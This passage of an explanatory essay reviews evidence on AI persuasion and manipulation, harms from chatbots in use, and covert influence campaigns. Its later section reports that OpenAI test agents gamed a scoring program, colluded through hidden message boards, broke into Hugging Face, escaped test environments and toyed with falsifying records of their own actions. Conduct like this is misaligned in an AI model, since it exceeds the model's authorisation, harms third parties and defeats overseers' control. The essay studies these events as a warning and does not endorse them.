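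Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 400 results from about 200 studies of nudging and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of that size would put the average nudged person ahead of about 67% of people who had not been nudged, compared with 50% if nudging had no effect. Mertens and colleagues found signs of publication bias but thought that nudging still worked. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a stronger correction for the bias, and the average effect fell to 0.04, which would put the average nudged person ahead of only about 52%. They concluded that no evidence remained that nudges work on average.

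Mertens and colleagues replied that averaging such different nudges hides the ones that work. Maier and colleagues agreed that some nudges probably work. The nudge units' results suggest that the typical nudge has a small but real effect. These results are the best guide because they don't depend on guessing how many failed studies went unpublished.

Changing a default can do much more, although few of the nudge units' trials tested this. When one American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out, 86% took part, compared with 49% of similar employees who had to sign up. But the effect shrinks over time. James Choi and colleagues (2024) followed nine such plans and found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income, partly because people withdrew the money when they changed jobs.

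### What to expect from a new persuader

A new persuader, human or machine, will probably change very few firm opinions among people who also hear the other side. The effect should be larger on subjects people know little about, and when the message fits what they already want to believe. Early studies may exaggerate the effect, as they did for nudges, so large trials published regardless of their results deserve the most weight.

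A small effect can still matter a great deal. If a persuader reaches a billion people and changes the behaviour of one in a hundred, it has influenced ten million people, and a shift of three or four percentage points can decide a close election.

Control of the medium is more worrying than eloquence. Radio helped the Nazis only after they took control of it from their opponents, and many workers join pension plans because their employer enrols them unless they opt out. A chatbot that many people used as their main source of news and advice would have both kinds of control, since its developer could choose which facts it mentioned and which options it suggested first. Competing chatbots would weaken that control if people used more than one.

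Some of what AI systems can do has no close precedent in these studies. RTLM broadcast the same words to everyone, and a canvasser talks to a voter once, for a few minutes. An AI system can hold long private conversations with millions of people and adjust to each of them. It could also run experiments like Working America's continuously, at very little cost. Persuasion might then work much better than it has in the past, and experiments with AI can test this directly.

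## Experiments on persuasion, manipulation and nudging by AI

AI persuasion is easier to test than radio propaganda because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to an AI system or a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with an AI system or a human who argued for that position, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and all the effects below are differences from that group.

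### AI against debaters and canvassers

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to professionals. To find talented amateurs, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues that everyone would argue about. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the random members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

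| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

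The last row compares the debaters with the AI systems in the same experiment, while the other rows use the AI average across all three. The AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points when measured the same way as the last row.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. Even the best human, a coached debater, was four points behind the AI. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

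### Speed, length and the number of claims

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more facts. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

Limiting the AI's message length and speed made much more difference. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

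This is strong evidence that the AI won because it could write so much so quickly, rather than because it had special insight into people. Hackenburg and colleagues think its advantage came from the number of factual claims it made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

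However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The debaters' claims rose by 54% after coaching, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies a total of about 4.6. The slowed AI made 12 and still only tied with them. Going from 12 claims to 37, or about 1.6 doublings, gained the AI 4.2 points, which is 2.6 points per doubling. Going from 4.6 claims to 12 is about 1.4 doublings, so if each doubling had the same effect, the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points. Either the debaters got more out of each claim, or long and fast messages also persuade in some other way, perhaps by leaving readers less time to think of objections. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects.

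The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. An earlier paper in *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Tailoring messages to the individual had only a small effect in that study, which is some reason to doubt that AI will persuade people mainly through personalization.

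It is debatable whether this counts as rational persuasion. The AI offered reasons and evidence openly, but nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes, and a listener who can't check them hasn't really weighed them. Accurate claims may still leave the listener better informed than a slogan or an advertisement would, but the listener probably won't notice if the claims are false.

### Donations and what lasted

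The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change an opinion without giving anything up. Participants talked to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

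These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, typically about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

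A shift of 1.9 points after ten months is small, but it is more than most political messages achieve, and it came from a single short conversation. It also suggests that participants were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since people have little reason to keep that up for months. For someone trying to sway an election, a conversation the day before the vote might have several times the effect of one the previous spring.

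### Hidden goals and manipulative tactics

Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI systems to persuade people with information. Akbulut and colleagues tested what happens when an AI has a hidden goal and has instructions to manipulate. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and covered three subjects:

- In public policy, the AI tried to turn people for or against a policy. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group.
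- In finance, it steered them towards a safe fund or a risky one. They could then invest part of a small bonus in the mix they had chosen.
- In health, it promoted one of two food supplements. They could then give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as participants learned afterwards.

About a third of the participants talked to an AI that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another third talked to an AI that had the same goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The rest read a set of cards that favoured one side. The experiments therefore compared AI conversations with one-sided written material, which is a harder test than comparing them with nothing.

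In the policy conversations, a second AI model found at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the AI's replies when the AI had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it did not. The lower figure matters because a campaign manager who only gave an AI a goal could get some manipulation without asking for it.

More manipulation didn't reliably make the AI more successful. On policy, the AI changed more beliefs than the cards did and got more people to sign petitions, both with and without instructions to manipulate, but the two versions didn't differ significantly. The AI had the most influence in finance, where the instructions to manipulate helped it strengthen views that people already leaned towards, but not reverse the views of people who disagreed. In health, the AI without the instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views, and the AI with them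 was better than both the cards and the other version at reversing views.

Results also varied by tactic. People were less likely to move in the AI's direction when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it cast doubt on their surroundings or attacked other groups. These are only correlations, and the AI could easily have turned to fear or guilt because it was already failing to persuade.

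The results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two, so a finding about British or American participants may not hold for most of the world's users. Still, the results of both Akbulut and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that an AI that gives people many reasons to do what its operator wants may be about as effective as one that plays on their fears. If so, rules against manipulative tactics would prevent the harm of the attempt itself, which Akbulut and colleagues call process harm, but would not stop much of the influence.

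### Writing assistants

A writing assistant that suggests the next few words can influence people without making an argument, whereas people in a debate know that someone is trying to persuade them. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant that favoured one answer. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

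In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total, on subjects such as standardised tests and the death penalty. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people did not notice that its suggestions were biased or had influenced them. The assistant shifted attitudes more than the same kind of suggestions shown as a plain list, so reading the arguments can't fully explain the change. People may come to believe things partly because they have just written them.

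The writing assistants' suggestions are close to nudges, since writers could ignore them all. But a pre-ticked box affects only one decision, whereas the assistants changed opinions that people might later act on in other ways. The experiments covered short pieces of writing, so we can't tell from them what years of use would do.

### Biased advice

An AI can also pass on its mistakes to the people who use it. In an earlier study, the psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute asked participants to classify images of tissue samples as healthy or diseased with help from an AI that always made the same kind of error. People could do the task well alone, and the AI's errors were visible. Many participants followed its advice anyway, and they kept making the same kind of error when they later worked without it.

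The disease was fictitious and the participants were not doctors. Trained specialists might be harder to mislead, although other studies have found that wrong advice from AI misleads medical staff too. The lasting effect is the more worrying result, because staff could keep making a faulty system's mistakes after a hospital had withdrawn it.

### Repeated messages

Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, ran three experiments to test whether biased content influences people more when they see it more than once. They built imitations of Google search, Twitter and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. They recruited 1,488 American voters, showed them short biographies of two candidates, and then gave them up to three rounds of content that favoured one candidate, the other or neither.

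The search experiment gave all groups access to the same kinds of web pages and varied only their order, so it was a nudge. On the imitation Twitter, two of the 14 posts in each round were news alerts that criticised one candidate. The imitation Alexa read out prepared answers to questions that participants picked from a list. None of the experiments used a modern chatbot, so the results apply to AI assistants only by analogy.

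Epstein and colleagues measured the percentage increase in the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate:

(p′ − p) / p × 100

Here p is the number of supporters before the biased content, and p′ is the number afterwards. This measure produces much bigger figures than the change in vote share. If 50 out of 100 people support a candidate at first and 60 do later, the measure gives an increase of 20%, but the candidate's vote share has risen by only 10 percentage points.

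| Platform | Candidates | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Noticed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Clinton and Trump, 2016 | 14.3% | 20.2% | 22.6% | 26.4% |
| Twitter | Two Australians, 2019 | 49.7% | 61.8% | 69.1% | 2.2% |
| Alexa | Two Australians, 2019 | 72.1% | 91.2% | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Each repetition increased the effect, though the third round added less than the second. The very large figures for the Australian election are weak evidence about real elections, because Epstein and colleagues deliberately chose Americans who had barely heard of either candidate. Apart from two short biographies, everything these voters knew about the candidates came from the experiment, and no rival campaign, newspaper or friend could contradict it. The search experiment was somewhat more realistic because its undecided voters already knew a lot about Clinton and Trump, and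 its effect was far smaller.

Participants also answered the same questions after each round, which may have hinted at what the researchers were looking for. The researchers didn't check whether the changes lasted even a day. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that many other sources could outweigh a biased search engine. They reply that real users might see similar bias hundreds of times, and that opponents can't counteract bias on a platform that one large company controls. The objection and the reply are both reasonable, but the experiment included no competing sources, so it can't show which matters more.

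### Do warnings and disclosures help?

Warnings are an easy defence to add, and they have worked in some experiments and failed in others. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some writers that their AI assistant might be biased and told others afterwards that it had been, but neither approach reduced the assistant's influence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

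Warnings did better in the medical task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three new versions of it with 616 participants. In the first, they told some people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. Although the two statements are equivalent, people who heard about the errors followed fewer of the bad suggestions and picked up less of the AI's bias. In the second, a general warning about AI errors also reduced how much bias people picked up. The third included a group that worked without AI, which made fewer mistakes than the people who had the AI's help, including those who had seen the warning.

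The most encouraging trial used much more detailed disclosures. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot secretly tried to push them towards a harmful belief, such as a favourable view of risky investments. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the screen labelled each manipulative reply, and they could click to see the relevant phrase, the tactic and the likely motive.

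People without the disclosures moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, while those with them moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Those with the disclosures also thought much less of the chatbot's intentions and ethics, although the disclosures had a smaller effect on whether they planned to take its advice. Only 4.6% of their messages questioned the chatbot's motives, and about 40% offered no resistance.

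The main problem is that the warnings relied on information a real manipulator would not reveal. The chatbot chose a tactic before it wrote each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI detector's labels hardly matched theirs. The trial is therefore good evidence that accurate disclosures would help people, but nobody yet has a reliable way to produce them.

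The trial also couldn't separate the benefit of the detailed labels from that of the first notice, since no group received the notice alone. And every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether false alarms would put people off honest advice.

The results may be mixed because warnings help when people have something to check. Someone who suspects a medical AI can look at the tissue sample again, and a reader who sees a labelled phrase knows exactly what to distrust, but a writer who accepts a few suggested words about the death penalty has no obvious error to find. This explanation fits the experiments so far, but they differ in many other ways, and no one has tested it directly.

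### How a small shift could decide an election

Take an election in which one side leads by 51% to 49%. Suppose that 40% of the leading side's voters use one AI assistant, and that it persuades 5% of those users to switch:

- The assistant's users make up 0.40 × 51 = 20.4% of all voters.
- The switchers make up 0.05 × 20.4 = 1.02% of all voters.
- The leading side falls to 51 − 1.02 = 49.98%, and the other side rises to 49 + 1.02 = 50.02%.

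In an election with a million voters, about 10,200 people would switch, and the trailing side would win by 400 votes. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. The other 95% of the leading side's users would vote as they had intended.

The result depends heavily on the original lead. With the same 40% of users, the assistant would have to move nearly 10% of them to overturn a 52–48 result, and nearly 23% to overturn 55–45.

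A 12.9-point shift in an experiment measures how far opinions moved, while moving 5% of users means getting that many people to change sides. Someone who goes from 80 to 67 on a scale of agreement still agrees. Voters also know more about candidates than about most policies. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for real candidates, and in the 2024 American presidential election the chatbots moved the other side's supporters by no more than about four points on a 100-point scale. The shifts were around ten points in Canada and Poland. If only a tenth of an assistant's users were undecided, it would have to persuade half of them to move 5% of all users. That seems unlikely in a famous contest, but it might be possible in a local referendum on an obscure question.

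The example also assumes that every assistant in use has the same leaning. Suppose instead that 40% of voters on each side use assistants, and that half of these users have one that favours the trailing side and half one that favours the leader. Each assistant still persuades 5% of the opposing voters who use it. The leading side loses 0.05 × 0.20 × 51 = 0.51 points and gains 0.05 × 0.20 × 49 = 0.49 points. It still wins, by 50.98% to 49.02%.

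If three-quarters of the users had the assistant that favours the trailing side, the leader would lose 0.765 points, gain 0.245, and win by 50.48% to 49.52%. The effects of rival assistants therefore only partly cancel out when one is more popular. They would not cancel out at all if the assistants leaned the same way, which could happen because developers train them on similar text or because a government pressures all of them.

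Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to AI, the developer could still influence the result by deciding which positions its model would argue for. Voters could punish an openly biased newspaper by reading another one, but they might never find out that an assistant had changed one vote in a hundred.

### Lost autonomy as an existential harm

So far the harm has been a wrong belief or a changed vote, which people can later correct. The legal scholar Joshua Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that AI could do deeper damage by eroding people's ability to decide for themselves. He expects that as AI gets better at making decisions, creating things, caring for others and even leading, relying on human judgement will make less sense, so people will practise these skills less and gradually lose them. Krook thinks we wrongly treat such skills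 as a permanent part of being human, and that the greatest danger is people becoming more like machines, not AI becoming humanlike.

On Krook's view, humanity would lose much of what made its future valuable if it permanently lost the ability to think critically and choose its own course. This would be a catastrophe even if nobody died and no AI seized power. Krook presents the argument as being in line with gradual disempowerment, but the loss he describes is partly psychological. People who had lost the habit of judging for themselves might not see anything wrong, while people who had lost only political power might still want it back.

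One reply is that people have always depended on others for their beliefs. Most of us accept what doctors, teachers and newspapers tell us about things we can't check, and few people would say that a patient who takes a doctor's advice has lost their autonomy. People can also be influenced and still be able to judge for themselves. Even in the experiments where AI was most persuasive, many opponents kept their original view, and most of the average change in opinion had disappeared within ten months.

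Existential harm also has to be permanent, or nearly so. People can relearn a skill if some of them still have it, or if good instructions survive. Countries have taught whole populations to read within a few generations. For the loss to be permanent, AI would have to remove both the skill and the desire to relearn it in every country, or something else would have to stop people from acting on that desire.

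This reply is convincing against the idea that ordinary persuasion is an existential harm. It is weaker against heavy dependence over a lifetime, because a doctor's patients still make most of their own decisions, and different doctors disagree. If a few AI systems advised nearly everyone on nearly everything, few people might still have the independent judgement to notice a shared mistake. The experiments by Vicente and Matute slightly support Krook's mechanism, since participants followed bad advice on a task they could do well alone. But the experiments lasted for only 85 images, and nothing in them suggests that the damage was permanent. No experiment could easily test whether a whole society would lose the ability to recover.

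### Paid attention and one-sided conversations

The participants in these studies had agreed to take part, and most were paid, so researchers could count on a level of attention that political campaigns rarely get. If only one person in twenty finished a 14-minute conversation with a campaign's chatbot, an average shift of 12.9 points among those who finished would be about 0.6 points across everyone the campaign contacted. The 1.9 points that remained months later would be about 0.1. Lower attention may also help explain why nudges have had much smaller effects in government trials than in academic papers.

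An assistant that people already use has less trouble getting their attention. Hundreds of millions of people start conversations with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how much a stranger's chatbot could influence an unwilling voter, while providing too little evidence about a trusted assistant that someone consults every day. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could return for several conversations, but usually on different issues, so we don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations on one subject would accumulate or fade.

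In most of these studies, no one argued the other side. In a real campaign, a voter who hears 37 claims from one side's chatbot might hear 37 more from the other side's, and the effects could then largely cancel out.

Nearly all of the conversations were in writing, which suits AI because a canvasser on a doorstep can also use their voice and face, and friends can draw on years of trust. Hackenburg and colleagues also stopped their human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, so that nobody could secretly use AI. This made the comparison cleaner but may have slowed the humans down. Since speed seems to be important, a campaign worker with ready-made answers might have done better.

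Ethics committees also limit these experiments, because researchers can't deliberately do serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues used small bonuses and invented products, and did not study companionship, romance or especially vulnerable people. Researchers also could not reproduce the conditions in which hate radio did its damage in Rwanda, where armed men backed the message with force.

In all of these experiments, people chose what the AI should argue for, so the results apply most directly to states, firms and campaigns that use AI to influence the public. A misaligned system would have the same speed and supply of facts if it tried to persuade its developers to leave it running. But none of these studies tested whether an AI would try this on its own, or whether engineers watching for it would be as easy to persuade as the public.

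## Harms observed from AI systems in use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published study of the harm that conversations with chatbots might do in everyday use. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025.

Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they had a commercial reason to find little harm. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, worked elsewhere and had earlier helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argued that the danger was serious.

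### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues count someone as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

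| What is distorted | What counts as severe potential | How often | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

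(Signs of distorted actions were more common than severe potential because the researchers also looked for them in moderate cases.)

Claude seldom invented falsehoods. More often, it confirmed suspicions that people brought to it, such as that relatives or the government were stalking them, with words like “CONFIRMED”. Other people asked Claude for the exact words to send a partner, sent them, and later wrote things like “it wasn't me”. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those about software.

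Anthropic stresses in its summary that users asked for this help and seldom objected to it. The help therefore doesn't fit Akbulut and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires an aim to change someone's mind. It is closer to the loss of judgement that Krook describes.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to regret something they had done, but people who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversation favourably. A company that relied on ratings would therefore get little warning of the most common problem.

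Sharma and colleagues tested whether training might make this worse. They scored up to 32 replies to the same message with a model of the kind developers use in training, then selected the reply with the highest score. The share of disempowering replies didn't change much. Training with such a model may not encourage these replies, but it doesn't do much to prevent them.

Even at a low rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, or nearly 28 million a year. About 48,000 a day would contain signs that someone had adopted a false belief. The number of people affected may be lower, because one person in a long crisis could account for many of these conversations.

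The severe rates are less certain than they look, because another Claude model did the rating. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but by that measure, rating a moderate case as severe would count as agreement. Moderate potential to distort beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential. If the model had wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those cases would make up more than half of the severe ones.

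The researchers also missed some harm because they saw each conversation separately and couldn't follow users afterwards. They didn't compare these users with people who took the same problem to a friend, a horoscope or a search engine. Friends, too, tend to reassure people who ask whether they are in the wrong. The study is good evidence that chatbots sometimes reinforce delusions and take over personal decisions, but not that users are worse off than they would be without chatbots.

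### Deaths and mental-health crises

Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024 after becoming deeply attached to chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others. The companies did not admit liability in Garcia's case, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*.

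By the end of 2025, there were at least ten known lawsuits against OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, involving ten people, seven of whom had died by suicide (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026, *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*). By March 2026, OpenAI faced more than a dozen suits over deaths and other harm, including one about a murder-suicide in which ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced a man's paranoid delusions (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*). In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

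These are allegations, and a settlement doesn't prove them. Many of the people involved may also have been ill or distressed before they used a chatbot. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder claims ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. A court would have to decide how much of this his illness would have caused without ChatGPT.

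It is also hard to tell from doctors' case reports whether a chatbot caused a patient's psychosis. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and other psychiatrists described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also been sleeping very little and taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

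In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal plans or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week in the first group and 560,000 in the second. These figures include everyone who showed such signs, whatever the cause.

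About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 out of 800 million people would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised or lowered the risk by 1%, there would be 720 more or fewer deaths a year. Researchers can't tell from lawsuits whether chatbots raise or lower the risk, because families sue over deaths but have no reason to sue when a chatbot talks someone out of suicide.

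A randomised trial would be difficult too, because 10,000 people followed for a year would have only about one suicide among them. Researchers would need health records for very large numbers of people, matched with the companies' chat records. Lawsuits may at least reveal what the companies knew, as lawsuits against tobacco companies did. Frances and colleagues expect plaintiffs to argue that companies failed to warn users and withheld information about the risks.

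Chatbots plausibly contributed to some of these deaths, but nobody yet knows how many, or whether chatbots have prevented others. Any deaths they caused would be a harm done by firms as well as by AI, since companies designed the products and decided who could use them.

### Covert influence campaigns

Governments and political consultants have also used AI to pose as ordinary people online, so far with little visible success. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write posts, comments and articles. It rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for a campaign that stays within one community on one platform, to 6, for one that provokes a government response or violence.

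In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts. Claude wrote posts and decided when each account should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

This is reasonable evidence that cheap AI writing doesn't automatically attract readers. Fake accounts have no guaranteed audience, unlike the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But the Breakout Scale measures how far a message spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. And AI companies can report only the campaigns they catch, which may be the clumsier ones.

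Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring persuasion in their study of a pro-Russian website that posed as an American news outlet. After the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' articles, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. In this case AI mainly made propaganda easier to produce.

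The same site helped spread a false story that Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid, and the story reached members of Congress. No one has shown that it would not have reached them without AI, or that it changed a vote.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The people behind these campaigns chose what the AI should do, but in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

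OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software, with their safeguards weakened and each agent on an isolated virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages on a system they all used to install software.

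Agents had first done this during training in May. An OpenAI team noticed some of it later that month, but the managers who dealt with an outage in early July did not know about the messages or understand their importance. Their staff rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

Three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated the following days. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Within hours, agents found a way to produce the test's answers without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also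 check how they got the answers, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, and the attack did not improve their scores.

Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but returned to its goal of finding a solution. A second paused until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

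The intruders reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no sign that they had altered its public models and data. The agents also copied some private test data to a public page and later gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

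Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring. It fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. Commercial AI models refused to help analyse the attack because the material looked like hacking, so the company's staff used a freely available model instead.

Luck may also have helped. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended then. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and began stopping the tests. The next day, it linked the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had begun nine days earlier.

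The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation and restricted its scope. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to use AI to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk said that this AI was “very credulous” and often swayed by the agents' reasoning. The broad account is still well supported, because OpenAI, the outside researchers and the victim each published versions that largely agree.

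There have been other incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May 2026 METR documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments or faking results. The Indian Express says Anthropic and Meta have reported smaller incidents of their own.

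### What the attack means for the takeover argument

The attack supports Carlsmith's premise that it is hard to build AI systems that never seek power in unintended ways. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group, as instrumental convergence predicts. The attack also weakens Grace's point that systems with short-term goals have little reason to gather resources, because these agents spent days gaining control of other people's computers when their only goal was to pass a test.

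Arbital predicted that copies of an AI system would cooperate perfectly. The agents cooperated well, but not perfectly. Some deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scoring program responded, which is evidence against a general drive to survive. Others got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

The attack is not evidence that AI systems want lasting control over people. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. The damage was tiny compared with the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's argument. The attack is also no evidence of whether agents could keep running after their developer tried to shut them down, or overcome a government determined to stop them.

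Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* describes the breach as a failure of safeguards in a research setting rather than a sign that rogue agents are about to take over. That description is fair but only partly reassuring, because a dangerous new model would also spend its first weeks in a research setting. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

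The attack also gives some support to the view that weaker systems will fail in obvious ways, giving developers time to learn. OpenAI responded by delaying training runs and tightening its security. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot but thinks it might be the last. It would be the last if later systems became better at hiding such behaviour, which nobody can yet rule out.

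### Surveillance in Xinjiang and targeting in Gaza

The most serious harms involving AI so far have come from states that used it on purpose. In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras and phones, and flags people for investigation. According to leaked government documents published by an international group of journalists in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 on criminal grounds.

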